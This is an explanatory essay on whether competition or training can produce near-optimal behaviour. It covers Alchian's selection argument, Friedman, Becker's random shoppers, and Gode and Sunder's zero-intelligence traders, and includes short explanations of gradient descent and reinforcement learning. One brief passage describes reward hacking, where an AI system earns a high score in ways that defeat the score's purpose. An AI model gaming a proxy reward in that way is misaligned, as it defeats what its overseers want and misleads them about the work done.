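# Selection without optimisation: whether competition or training can produce near-optimal behaviour

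## What selection is, and what counts as near-optimal

A selection argument explains good behaviour in a population by which of its members survive. Firms with poor practices lose money and close, so most of the firms still trading have sound practices, even if no manager could say which practices are sound. The economist Armen Alchian made this case for markets in 1950. In machine learning, the argument is that training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so a trained system can come to act like an expert whether or not it understands the task.

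People infer that because competition and training keep what works, the resulting behaviour is close to the best possible. We need to define "keep", "works" and "best" before we can judge that inference.

### Selection and optimisation by an agent

In optimisation, the familiar way to get a good result, an agent compares its options by their expected results and chooses the best, like a driver who looks up three routes and takes the fastest. Selection is a process in which some variants last longer or leave more copies than others because of how they perform, without anyone involved having to compare options.

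*Unconscious Economics* (Lagerros, 2019) separates three ways an incentive can change behaviour, using the example of video creators who are paid by the view. The first is conscious motive, where creators work out that vague, teasing titles attract clicks and write them on purpose. The second is reinforcement, where a creator makes videos she likes, notices that some did well, and does more of what worked, with no theory of why. The third is selection, where creators whose titles are naturally a bit more clickbait-like get more views, gain influence and make it harder for the rest to compete. Even if every creator keeps writing as before, the typical title on the platform drifts towards clickbait because the mix of successful creators has changed.

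Lagerros suspects that reinforcement and selection matter more than conscious motive, which is what economics courses mostly teach. Two common objections to economic reasoning are that most people have too much integrity to chase every incentive, and that most would not know how to maximise views if they tried. These objections apply to conscious motive but not to reinforcement or selection.

Lagerros offers no data on video titles, but Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) studied something similar in *The evolution of online news headlines*, which tracked about 40 million English-language headlines over two decades. Headlines grew by roughly a quarter of a word each year. Verbs, pronouns, question words such as "why" and negative sentiment became more common, while terse noun phrases, which made up about half of *New York Times* headlines in 2000, became less common. Outlets of higher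 and lower journalistic quality changed in much the same way. Nickl and colleagues argue that this process doesn't require anyone to have insight, because a headline that many people see is more likely to be used as a model for the next one.

However, their data are observational and cannot separate the three routes. *The New York Times* and the clickbait site Upworthy both ran A/B tests, in which editors deliberately look for a more successful headline by showing different versions to different readers and keeping the one that does best. Some of the lengthening may also have nothing to do with clicks. Space is less limited on a screen than on paper, and in one study that Nickl and colleagues cite, journalists who rewrote headlines for the web made them longer without affecting the click rate. The drift is well documented, but the share of it that happened without a planner is unknown.

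Results like these can easily look planned. *Optimisation* (Douglas, 2026) attributes an entity's reliable success at achieving some outcome to two possible causes. Predictions about how to achieve the outcome may guide the entity's behaviour, or selection may have shaped the behaviour to achieve it. A hacker looking for a way into a secure system is an example of the first, and bacteria developing resistance to an antibiotic are an example of the second. Many cases involve both, and every predictor itself emerged from some selective process.

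Douglas argues that people who mistake a product of selection for a predictor are prone to three errors. First, they may expect its behaviour to carry over to new circumstances as a plan would, when it often carries over badly. Human appetites, for example, evolved under other conditions, and people now eat enough ice cream to damage their hearts. Second, they may see an intention where there is none. Third, they may find little computation inside it and conclude that it cannot be very refined, when the refinement happened earlier, in a long search that left no trace except the product itself.

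The line between selection and prediction is blurry. One commenter on the post asked whether prediction is just selection among hypotheses, carried on internally, and the suggestion has some merit. The useful distinction is where the testing takes place. Natural selection tests candidates in the world, while a chess program tests candidate moves inside its own representation of the game. As Demski (2019) points out in *Selection vs Control*, an internal search of this kind can do only as well as the model it runs on, but how well the agent has done depends on the real consequences.

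In technical usage, the word "optimisation" covers both kinds, which causes a lot of confusion. The entry *Optimization* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, reserves the word for processes that search for plans predicted to hit an improbable target. Machine-learning researchers apply it to training procedures that make no such predictions. As-if optimisation is a neutral term for behaviour that matches what an optimiser would do, whatever produced it.

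### The three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation). Different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, finds that most such summaries share this core.

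The list does not include genes. Lewontin remarks that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture, and that the types need not compete for anything scarce. He also describes experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which the candidates were bare RNA molecules. An enzyme copied them in a test tube containing a chemical that hinders copying. The ordinary strand doubled every 4.1 minutes, and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes.

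Fitness is the factor by which a variant's share or number grows in one round of selection. If a round lasts two minutes, the mutant's fitness is 2 and the ordinary strand's is about 1.4. If the raw materials lasted for an hour, a mixture that began half and half would end with more than 40,000 mutants for each ordinary strand. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so neither gained on the other. Fitness therefore depends on both the variant and its environment, and a change of environment can remove a variant's advantage.

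The conditions also guarantee less than people tend to assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects counterexamples, including populations that meet all three conditions without changing, because selection holds several variants in balance. Another objection, from the philosopher Samir Okasha, is more relevant to firms and creators. Even if successful parents have more offspring, and offspring generally resemble their parents, nothing spreads if the parents with many offspring are the ones whose offspring don't resemble them. For selection to spread a trait, offspring must inherit whatever made their parents successful. Famous video channels, for instance, might attract many imitators who copy the music and logo but miss what made the channel work, while equally good but obscure channels attract a few who copy faithfully.

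### How markets and training select

In a market, the candidates are firms' ways of doing things, such as their prices, recipes and hiring rules. The criterion, meaning the measured result that determines what persists, is realised profit. A bakery that makes a profit can open a second shop, and one that loses money for long enough closes. A recipe is inherited when the second shop uses it or when rivals imitate it. Variation comes from newcomers, experiments and copying errors. The bakers may all plan carefully, but selection does not depend on it, because a good recipe earns the same profit whether its owner found it by study or by accident.

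Training a neural network works differently in detail. A network is a large formula that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which the largest systems have many billions. The designers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs do on a set of examples. Gradient descent then works out, for all the weights at once, whether a slight increase in each would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

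new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

If a model has a single weight *w* and a loss of (*w* − 3)², then at *w* = 0 the loss is 9 and its slope is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the weight to 0.6 and reduces the loss to 5.76. The next step moves the weight to 1.08 and reduces the loss to about 3.69. Further steps bring the weight arbitrarily close to 3, although each step uses only the slope at the current weight. In practice, the procedure estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is why it is called stochastic gradient descent.

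Strictly speaking, gradient descent has no population, and some readers of Douglas's post objected to his classing it as selection because it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another reader replied that it in effect picks one small step from all the possible small steps. Whichever view is right, a measured result determines which behaviour stays in both gradient descent and selection from a population, and foresight plays little or no part. The argument relies mainly on these shared features.

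Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the right output in advance but a person or program can score the result. The system follows a policy, a rule that turns situations into actions, usually with an element of chance. After it acts, it receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward than usual more probable. A language model might attempt the same problem sixteen times and get it right four times. Training makes the kind of working that appeared in the four correct attempts more likely and other kinds less likely, and the next sixteen attempts may include six correct ones. This resembles selection more closely than plain gradient descent does, because the attempts vary and the better ones have more influence on later attempts. The policy itself need not represent the reward or aim at it. Douglas describes the process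 as shaping a system to take high-reward actions without its wanting reward as such.

### Three standards of near-optimality

The outcome can be called near-optimal by at least three standards. *Best tried* compares behaviour with the variants that exist, judged by the selection criterion. *Best available* uses the same criterion but compares behaviour with all possible variants. *Best for the purpose* compares behaviour with what the people who rely on the process want from it, which may differ from the criterion.

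Video titles again show how much these can differ. Suppose there are only four possible styles of title, creators have tried three of them, and views determine which creators grow. The viewers' purpose is to find videos they are glad to have watched. The invented figures give the results for every 1,000 people who see a title.

| Style of title | Tried? | Clicks (criterion) | Glad they watched (purpose) |
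|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | Yes | 30 | 27 |
| Question | Yes | 40 | 24 |
| Vague promise | Yes | 50 | 10 |
| Startling number | No | 80 | 20 |

Selection on clicks fills the platform with vague promises. This is the best style tried so far, so no creator can gain clicks by copying a neighbour. It falls well short of the best available style, the startling number, which would draw 80 clicks but which nobody has thought of. Vague promises are also the worst of the four styles for the purpose of serving viewers. More inventive creators would not fix this. If one of them thought of the startling number and everyone copied it, clicks would reach their maximum, but viewers would still be worse off than with plain descriptions.

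Clicks are a proxy here, a criterion used in place of a purpose that is harder to measure. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system earns a high score in ways that defeat the score's purpose, and the table shows a mild version of this problem.

The selection criterion can also change, and a style that succeeds under one criterion may not succeed under the next. In 2013 Upworthy's long, teasing headlines spread widely on Facebook, whose feed then favoured whatever drew clicks. Nickl and colleagues recount that when Facebook began to prioritise other signals, such as comments and time spent reading, Upworthy's articles became less visible and the business faltered.

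### Acting well without a correct model

An agent's model of the world is its internal account of how its actions lead to results, and the model is correct if its predictions are true. An agent acts well without a correct model if it gets good results even though its predictions are false or it has none.

Many useful things make no predictions. Demski's examples include the bottle cap, which does one job well with no sensors or moving parts, and the thermostat, which corrects a temperature without any model of why rooms get cold. People can also act effectively on a false model. A farmer might leave each field empty every third year because he believes a spirit demands it. The soil recovers anyway, and his harvests may match those of a neighbour who has studied soil chemistry. Douglas thinks that many customs, including elaborate ways of preparing food, have benefits that the people who follow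 them do not understand.

The difference between the farmer and his neighbour shows when conditions change. If both get a fertiliser that makes the empty year unnecessary, the neighbour can work out that she may now plant every year. The farmer keeps the empty year or, worse, decides that the spirit would accept a song in its place.

Experiments disagree about how often improvement happens without understanding. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* is a researcher's account of a replication from early 2020. In the original study, participants took turns trying to improve a wheel, each starting from the previous person's designs. The wheels got better, but the participants' understanding of them did not. In the replication, which used a rebuilt wheel and new tests of understanding, the two improved together. That weakens the original result, but it does not show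 that understanding produced the better wheels, because people may learn more from handling better wheels.

The inference from selection to near-optimal behaviour therefore depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Do good ways of behaving turn up among the candidates at all?
2. Does whatever made a candidate succeed pass to its successors or imitators?
3. Does the test favour better behaviour reliably enough, and for long enough, to outweigh luck?
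4. Can a candidate go on doing well with a false model of the world, or with none, when conditions change?
5. Does the criterion agree with what the people who rely on the process want from it?

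## Alchian's argument, premise by premise

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian brought selection into the theory of the firm. He argued that economists could keep their usual tools even if no firm is able to maximise profit, because the tools help to predict which firms will survive, whatever the owners know or want. He did not conclude that selection produces the best possible firms.

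The tools belong to marginal analysis, in which a firm expands until making one more unit would cost as much as it would bring in. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen instead set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, describes the debate that followed. Richard Lester argued that the theory had to be wrong because businessmen did not think in marginal terms, and Fritz Machlup defended it on the grounds that they did. Alchian later called both positions irrelevant.

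### Why "maximise profit" is no guide to action

Alchian starts from uncertainty. Owners cannot foresee what will happen, and many of their problems have too many variables for anyone to solve. Each course of action therefore has a spread of possible outcomes, and the spreads overlap.

Suppose a bakery owner will make a profit of between £20,000 and £40,000 next year if she carries on as she is. If she opens a second shop, she could end the year anywhere between a £40,000 loss and a £120,000 profit. If every figure in each range is equally likely, opening the shop has the higher average profit, £40,000 against £30,000. But it also has a one in four chance of a loss, and about a 44 per cent chance of doing worse than carrying on. She cannot choose between the two just by aiming to maximise profit, because nobody knows which one will earn more at the time she has to decide.

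Alchian took this point from the economist Gerhard Tintner. He accepted that the owner can choose the spread of outcomes she likes best, but her preference depends on her attitude to risk, so two sensible owners may choose differently. If she knows the odds, she could instead choose the option with the higher average outcome. Alchian thought this rule assumed away the problem, because an average leaves out the spread that made the choice hard. The rule is also little help if one bad year would bankrupt the firm.

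Levallois traces this concern with uncertainty to Alchian's work at RAND, a research organisation funded mainly by the US Air Force. Alchian's first study there covered 22 types of wartime aircraft. Planners forecast labour needs with a learning curve, which assumed that the labour per plane fell by a fifth each time output doubled. If the hundredth plane took 10,000 hours, the two-hundredth would take 8,000. For a run of 1,000 planes, Alchian found an average forecasting error of 25 per cent. With errors that large, nobody can tell whether a programme forecast to cost $90 million is cheaper than one forecast to cost $100 million. He concluded in 1949 that a choice between programmes is reliable only if their forecasts differ by more than the likely error.

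RAND's analysts also had trouble deciding what to optimise. In January 1950 they gave the Air Force a large study that ranked bombing systems mainly by the cost of inflicting a given amount of damage. Former aircrew objected that the study gave human lives, at best, the same weight as machinery.

Levallois argues that RAND influenced Alchian, citing the timing and the close match between Alchian's definition of uncertainty and his findings on aircraft. This is compatible with Alchian's own recollection that the argument began in a classroom discussion of Lester and Machlup, which his colleague Stephen Enke urged him to write up.

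### Firms need only beat the competition

Alchian argues that if owners cannot pick the most profitable action in advance, realised profit determines which actions prevail. In his account, any profit is enough for a firm to survive.

A firm can pass this test without having the lowest possible costs. Imagine three bakeries that make a loaf for £2.00, £2.20 and £2.50 in a town where bread sells for £2.40. The £2.50 bakery closes, and the other two stay open. If a newcomer then bakes a loaf for £1.80 and the price falls to £2.10, the £2.20 bakery closes as well. A way to make the same loaf for £1.20 may have existed all along, but missing it puts no bakery at a disadvantage, because no rival uses it.

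Alchian compares competition to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. Competition can therefore bring an industry up to the best method tried, which may not be the best one available. He adds that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to venturesome and lucky people rather than to those who gather facts and reason carefully.

Economists' standard way to close this gap was to assume perfect competition. If rivals are numerous and efficient enough, any firm that falls short of maximum profit makes a loss, so a firm makes a positive profit only if it makes the maximum profit. Alchian rejected this assumption as very implausible.

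### Travellers who choose at random

Alchian left out foresight entirely to show how much selection can do alone. In his example, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might call them wise. If the petrol supply moves to a different road, some of the travellers stranded there can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route. Plants similarly seem to reach for the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster. Alchian describes this as the environment adopting the individuals that suit it, even if no individual adapts.

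According to Alchian, this requires only a varied set of travellers willing to take risks. How varied they must be depends on the number of roads. If 1,000 travellers choose at random among ten roads, about 100 of them will take the one with petrol. If they choose among a million roads, the chance that any of them finds it is about one in a thousand. Alchian also points out that if enough people bet at random on a day's racing, someone will pick the winner of all eight races. With eight horses in each race, that takes about 17 million bettors on average. When possible methods far outnumber firms, firms choosing at random will usually miss the best ones.

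The example also makes inheritance look easy, because a traveller who starts on the right road stays on it and so keeps what made him succeed. But firms change their staff, recipes and suppliers, and the economist Sidney Winter later objected that Alchian had not explained what keeps a successful firm doing what made it successful.

### Predicting the industry without predicting the firm

Alchian defended his approach mainly by arguing that economists could still use it to make predictions. Suppose wages rise, and a survey finds that no employer has changed the size of its workforce in response. Lester would have counted this against the theory. Alchian replied that the average workforce can shrink anyway, because firms that use less labour per unit of equipment now have relatively lower costs and are more likely to survive.

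For example, half the bakeries in a region might each employ ten workers and spend £200 a day on equipment, while the other half each employ six workers and spend £500. Every bakery takes in £990 a day.

| | Daily cost at a wage of £60 | Daily cost at a wage of £80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten workers, £200 of equipment | £800 | £1,000 |
| Six workers, £500 of equipment | £860 | £980 |

At the lower wage, both kinds of bakery make a profit, and the ten-worker ones make more. At the higher wage, the ten-worker bakeries lose £10 a day and the six-worker ones earn £10. If takings stay the same and the loss-makers close, the average workforce falls from eight to six. This happens without any owner changing her workforce, so the owners who told the survey they had changed nothing were telling the truth.

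The prediction is about the direction of change in a population. It can hold even if six workers is not the best number and a bakery with four might do better. It can't be used to predict which firm will close, because luck may save some ten-worker bakeries and ruin some six-worker ones. Gary Becker later made a related point about consumers who choose at random.

Conversely, people who plan carefully under uncertainty will reach different conclusions, and Alchian notes that their choices taken together may look just like random ones. A wide range of behaviour in an industry therefore does not show that its members are choosing without thinking.

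### Long-lived firms and luck

Alchian used an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel to answer the objection that some firms last for a century, which seems too long to be luck. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins against each other, once a second for eight hours a day. The winner of the first toss takes the lead, and the pair stops playing as soon as the scores are level again.

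Scores can be level only after an even number of tosses. After two tosses, half the pairs have stopped. After four, three-eighths are still playing. In general, the chance of playing for *N* tosses without returning to equality is the same as the chance of being exactly level after *N* tosses, and for large *N* it is close to

√(2 / (π*N*))

Eight hours contain 28,800 seconds, so ten years of daily play come to about 105 million tosses. The formula then gives a chance of 0.000078, or 78 pairs out of a million.

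| Time | Tosses | Pairs still playing, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 28,800 | 4,700 |
| 1 year | 10.5 million | 250 |
| 10 years | 105 million | 78 |
| 100 years | 1.05 billion | 25 |
| 1,000 years | 10.5 billion | 8 |

Alchian gives slightly higher figures, a hundred-odd pairs after ten years and about a dozen after a thousand, with heirs taking over the game. If the players played only 220 days a year, the formula would give 100 pairs after ten years. Because of the square root, a game a hundred times as long still has a tenth as many players.

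Pairs also become more likely to survive the longer they last. A pair that has lasted one day has about a 5 per cent chance of lasting another year. After ten years, the chance is about 95 per cent, because the leader is by then almost 13,000 tosses ahead on average. In a real industry, people would probably attribute this to experience or good management.

Alchian concluded that we cannot infer skill from a firm's age until we know how many firms began and how large, risky and frequent their commitments were. If a firm's fate depended on one toss a week, about 1.1 per cent of firms would last a century by luck alone. That would leave about 11 survivors from 1,000 starters, but most likely none from ten. Alchian suggested that there may be fewer old firms than chance would predict.

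Skill still matters. Suppose one player in each pair wins 50.1 per cent of the tosses. After a day, nearly as many pairs would still be playing as in the fair game. But about 2,000 games would never return to equality, all with the favoured player ahead, compared with the 78 fair games still going after ten years. A small advantage can therefore eventually outweigh luck if it lasts and there are enough trials. A firm that makes a few large decisions each decade, however, faces far fewer trials than Borel's players, and its rivals may copy or overtake its advantage in the meantime.

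### Imitation, and trial and error

Alchian first showed what selection does without foresight, then added purposeful behaviour. Owners try to succeed, but they cannot calculate the best action, so they copy what successful firms seem to have in common. He thought this explained many business conventions, such as customary mark-ups, following a rival's prices, and orthodox accounting ratios. Copying also protects managers from blame, because a mistake is easier to excuse when it follows accepted practice. Since people copy imperfectly, they sometimes introduce a difference that works better than the original, and others then copy it. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

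When success is due to luck, copying it is no use. Someone who studied Borel's last 78 pairs would find that many of the leaders shared some habit, such as the hand they tossed with, but adopting that habit would not help.

Owners can also change something and see whether profits rise. Alchian argued that this leads to the best action only if the owner can compare the result with those of other actions, and if there is a path to the best position along which profits rise at every step. His example is a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. By always moving upwards it can reach the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it might first have to climb down or jump to another rock. Similarly, if switching to cakes would mean a year of losses, a bakery that improves its white loaf a little each month may never discover that it would earn more from cakes.

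A changing environment also makes it harder to learn from results. If a bakery alters its recipe in the same month that a rival closes, a rise in sales does not show that the new recipe is better. The owner learns only whether the result was tolerable. Alchian concluded that successful actions emerge in an economy because many firms try many things at once, and that a single firm cannot count on finding the best action by gradual search.

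Even the economy as a whole may not find the best method. Alchian distinguished the chance that a firm tries a method from the chance that the firm survives if it does. Suppose that 50 firms use an old method for every one that uses a better method. In each decade, 30 per cent of firms using the old method survive, compared with 90 per cent of those using the better one, and no new firms enter. After ten years, the old method is still about 17 times as common, and the better method doesn't overtake it until the fourth decade. If conditions change before then, the better method may never prevail. Alchian warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms will converge on the action that a firm with perfect foresight would have picked.

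### Friedman's stronger claim

Milton Friedman, who had refereed Alchian's paper, took that further step in a 1953 essay on method. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014) quotes the central passage, in which Friedman argues that under a wide range of circumstances firms behave as if they were rationally seeking to maximise their expected returns and knew all the relevant costs and demand. He did not think that businessmen solve equations, any more than an expert billiard player calculates angles. A firm's behaviour might come from habit or chance, but if it matches what a maximiser would do, the firm prospers and expands. Otherwise, the firm loses resources and needs outside money to keep going. He thought firms far from the maximum were unlikely to stay in business for long.

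In Alchian's argument, any firm that makes a profit survives. Friedman's conclusion also requires competition to raise the standard until only firms close to the maximum can make a profit. In the bread example, some bakery would have to find the £1.20 method. It would then have to keep using the method and expand, or others would have to copy it, until the price of bread fell to about £1.20. Ingredients, wages and tastes would have to stay much the same while this happened. If nobody finds the method, the price can settle near £1.80, and every surviving bakery will have costs 50 per cent higher than necessary. Each will be doing as well as its best rival, but an economist who models them as maximisers will badly underestimate their costs.

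Another gap is that Friedman's firms maximise expected returns, while markets reward realised returns. Realised returns converge on expected returns only if a firm can take many small, independent risks and stay in business throughout.

Friedman's version can still be useful without the added premise. An economist who treats the region's bakeries as maximisers will predict that a higher wage reduces the number of workers per oven, and Alchian's reasoning supports the same prediction. A correct prediction does not show that the bakeries are near the maximum, because industries at very different distances from it can move in the same direction.

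People often use the name "the Alchian thesis" for the idea that selection produces profit-maximising firms. Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, argues that Alchian carefully rejected this idea. Levallois disagrees and reads the 1950 paper as predicting that, given enough time, industries will consist of maximisers. One sentence in Alchian's paper supports Levallois. It says that survival conditions may push firms towards an optimum that nobody can know. But Kay has the better case, because Alchian wrote "may", refused to assume perfect competition, and ended with a warning against expecting convergence. Even the process Levallois has in mind, taken from the biologist Ronald Fisher's theory of natural selection, ends when the fittest existing type has taken over, which is again only the best of those tried.

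Manne and Zywicki use a later version of Alchian's argument to challenge behavioural economists, who study systematic errors in human judgement. They suggest that firms can act rationally even if their employees do not. Duplicate layers of approval that may look wasteful, for example, serve to catch biased decisions. They treat a firm's survival as some evidence that it is relatively efficient, and as a reason for regulators to hesitate before interfering.

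This claim is more modest than Friedman's because it compares surviving firms only with those that failed, but it is still hard to reconcile with Borel's coin-tossers. How much we can infer from a firm's survival depends on how many others started and how often they risked ruin, and a presumption in favour of every surviving firm leaves out both. A practice may also survive because the firm using it has a good product, even though the firm would do better without the practice.

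### Penrose's objection to the biology

The economist Edith Penrose criticised Alchian's approach in 1952. An essay in Liberty Matters (2017) quotes her complaint that biological analogies suggest explanations that do not depend on the "conscious willed decisions of human beings". She argued that firms grow because people look for profit, and that a theory that leaves this out no longer explains what it was meant to. The essay adds that someone has to discover a profitable strategy before other firms can adopt it.

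This is partly unfair to Alchian, who gave several pages to imitation and deliberate innovation and said that he was not denying purpose. But it exposes a weakness, because selection explains why a good method spreads after it has appeared and explains little about how it appeared. If good methods are rare among the possibilities, as petrol was on the million routes, the industry's performance may depend mostly on how well people search for them.

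Penrose also objected to biological analogies on political grounds. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, stresses her remark that they give the growth of firms an "aura of naturalness" and distract from questions of ethics and public policy. Penrose cited a history of social Darwinism, the use of evolution to defend unrestrained competition and inequality. Levallois connects the objection to Penrose's own life. In 1953 Penrose became secretary of a fund to defend Owen Lattimore, a colleague whom Senator Joseph McCarthy had accused of spying. Levallois does not claim that Penrose's politics caused her objection, and the objection has merit whatever its origin, because a firm's survival does not show that the conditions it survived under are good.

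In his 1953 reply, Alchian denied that the theory needed biology. An early draft of the original paper had no biological comparison, and he added one because readers told him it would help. Penrose answered by quoting Alchian's statement in the published version that the approach embodies the principles of evolution and natural selection.

Some of the evidence that Levallois collected supports Alchian here. In 1949 Alchian wrote to Friedman that he was borrowing from statistical mechanics as well as biology. He hoped to predict how an industry would behave without knowing any firm's plans, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without knowing the path of any molecule. The comparison explains how random individual behaviour can produce a steady average, but not why the average should shift towards firms with lower costs, because gas molecules are not eliminated as failing firms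 are. Alchian could drop the biological examples, as he said, but to explain that shift he still needs the three conditions for selection, and so the principle that Penrose quoted back to him.

Gojon (2023) describes another of her objections, which is harder to answer. She argued that if economists know which firms will survive, they know how to make a profit, and anyone who asked them could know it too. In the Chicago example, only the economist knows which road has petrol, and if he told the travellers, they would stop choosing at random. Alchian replied that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a particular case. This answers the objection well in the wage example, where an economist can see that more expensive labour favours firms that use less of it without knowing how a particular bakery should rearrange its shifts. But it doesn't help someone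 who claims that the surviving bakeries have found the best arrangement, because checking this would require the knowledge that Alchian said nobody has.

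## Efficient markets with traders who do not think

An experimenter who sets up a laboratory market knows the best arrangement, because she chooses each good's cost to its seller and value to its buyer. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder built such a market for computer traders that named prices at random. The traders achieved about 99 per cent of the possible gains. They learned nothing and none went out of business, so neither learning nor selection can explain the result.

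The constraints on the traders explain the result. Alchian's travellers picked roads at random, and all but a few ran out of petrol. If walls had closed off every road but one, no traveller would have dropped out, but the traffic would have looked the same, so an observer who saw only the traffic could not tell constraint from selection.

### Becker's random shoppers

Economists usually derive the law of demand, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, by assuming that consumers choose the combination of goods they like best. In 1962 Gary Becker derived it by assuming instead that consumers choose at random within a budget.

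Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, reduces the argument to a formula. A consumer spends her whole income on two goods, and chance determines the share that goes to each. Over many consumers,

average quantity bought = average share × income ÷ price

Suppose 1,000 shoppers each have £12 a week for apples and buns, and every way of splitting the money is equally likely. On average they spend £6 on apples, which buys six apples at £1 each or four at £1.50. If each shopper picks a new random split every week, a third of them will buy more apples after the price rise than before it. The average still falls because the same money buys fewer apples.

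Becker assumed that all splits were equally likely. Peck shows that the result holds for any distribution, but his proof assumes that the average share stays the same when the price changes. If a higher price somehow led shoppers to spend 80 per cent of their money on apples, the average number bought would rise to 6.4.

Peck also points out that, although nobody is optimising, the average matches the behaviour of a maximiser with particular tastes, in this case someone who always prefers to spend exactly half her money on apples. Becker drew the same lesson in a passage that Fresh Economic Thinking quotes. He argued that households behave "as if" they were rational and also "as if" they were irrational, and that falling demand curves support both descriptions equally well.

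Becker meant his random-shopper result as a defence of standard economics, but *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) turns it into a criticism. If assuming that people maximise makes no difference to the prediction, accurate predictions are no reason to keep the assumption. Economists also treat purchases as evidence of what people want, but random purchases do not reveal this. An orderly demand curve therefore does not show that a market serves its customers.

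Becker treated producers differently from shoppers. According to *Of Microfoundations*, he argued that more firms can cover their costs when the price is high, and that firms cannot run losses forever. His argument relies on selection for firms, because unprofitable ones have to leave the market, but not for shoppers, who have another £12 to spend the next week even if they choose badly.

### Kirzner's reply

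Becker's shoppers respond to a price that someone else has set. Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, objected in the same year that Becker had not got rid of rationality, because he assumed that consumers take prices as given (summarised in Langlois 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*).

Suppose the town has only 4,000 apples a week. At £1 each, shoppers try to buy 6,000, and some go home without any. At £1.50 they try to buy 4,000, so that is the equilibrium price, where supply equals demand. Becker's argument is correct about demand at each price, but it does not explain how the price rises from £1 to £1.50. A stallholder might notice that she sells out by noon and charge more, but she would then be acting with a purpose. Marcus Shera, writing for Econlib, summarises Kirzner as concluding that not everyone can be a price-taker if the market is to reach equilibrium,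 and that at least some people must act purposefully.

Shera adds that Becker's argument works only when a change alters what people are able to do. A mugger's threat to shoot changes the consequences of walking on but does not make it impossible. A pedestrian who fears being shot hands over his wallet, but one who chooses at random keeps walking just as often as if the mugger were not there.

Peter Boettke and Frédéric Sautet side with Kirzner in their introduction to a reissue of his *The Economic Point of View* (1960). They hold that the adjustment Becker described was really the market process at work, and that it presupposes people with objectives. Gode and Sunder's experiment supplied the missing step from random choices to prices, at least for one kind of market.

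### Gode and Sunder's experiment

Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that the work grew out of a course on program trading he designed after the 1987 stock market crash. Students first traded by hand, then wrote programs to trade for them. They wanted their programs to compete against one of his, so he and Gode wrote a program with a single line of code.

The market was a double auction with six buyers and six sellers, in which buyers could call out bids and sellers could call out asks at any time. Each buyer had a value for each unit she could buy, and each seller had a cost for each unit she could sell. One seller's first unit cost $34, for example, and her second cost $46. A buyer's profit on a unit was her value minus the price, and a seller's was the price minus her cost. No trader knew the others' values or costs.

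Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the rules. A new bid had to be higher than the standing bid, and a new ask lower than the standing ask. When a bid and an ask met or crossed, a trade took place at whichever price had come first, and all other bids and asks lapsed. Gode and Sunder compared three groups of traders under five patterns of supply and demand:

- Graduate business students, who traded for four minutes at a time.
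- Unconstrained programs, which named whole-number prices from 1 to 200 at random, even if a trade at that price would lose money.
- Constrained programs, which also chose at random, but with a ban on bidding above their value or asking below their cost.

The programs traded for 30 seconds at a time. Gode and Sunder called them "zero-intelligence" traders because they had no memory and no strategy.

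| | Students | Constrained programs | Unconstrained programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gains achieved | About 99% | About 99% | No more than about 90% |
| Prices | Settled quickly near equilibrium | Varied more, but moved towards equilibrium | Did not converge |
| Individual profits compared with equilibrium | Close, and slightly closer over time | Close, with no improvement over time | Much further away |

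Sunder was sure at first that the result came from bugs in the software. He and Gode spent months looking for them and found many, but fixing them made no difference.

### Why the ban on losses does so much

A market with four traders shows how this can happen. Ann values a concert ticket at £10 and Bob values one at £5. Supplying a ticket would cost Cara £2 and Dan £7. The largest possible total gain is £8, when Ann buys from Cara and the other two don't trade. If Ann buys from Dan and Bob buys from Cara, each trade gains £3, so the total is only £6.

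In each round, all four traders name a random price between £0 and £10, and the highest bidder trades with the lowest asker if the bid covers the ask. If traders are allowed to make losses, both tickets eventually sell, whichever buyer gets which. The buyers' values add up to £15 and the sellers' costs to £9, so the total gain is always £6, or 75 per cent of the maximum.

With the ban, Bob never bids above £5 and Dan never asks below £7, so Ann usually has the highest bid and Cara the lowest ask. The first trade is between them about 82 per cent of the time, and the average gain rises to about 95 per cent of the maximum. The ban prevents losses and makes random prices informative, since people who value a ticket more tend to bid more for it.

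Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, attribute high efficiency to the market's rules, provided that traders follow them. They identify three ways to lose gains: traders accept losses, which the ban prevents; they fail to agree on profitable trades, which repeated bidding makes less common; or they displace others who would have gained more. Displacement accounts for the missing 5 per cent in the ticket example, and the loss from it depends partly on how many traders are just outside the group that ought to trade. Sunder describes a simple model with one ideal buyer, one ideal seller and an unlimited number of such outsiders, in which expected efficiency still never falls below about 80 per cent.

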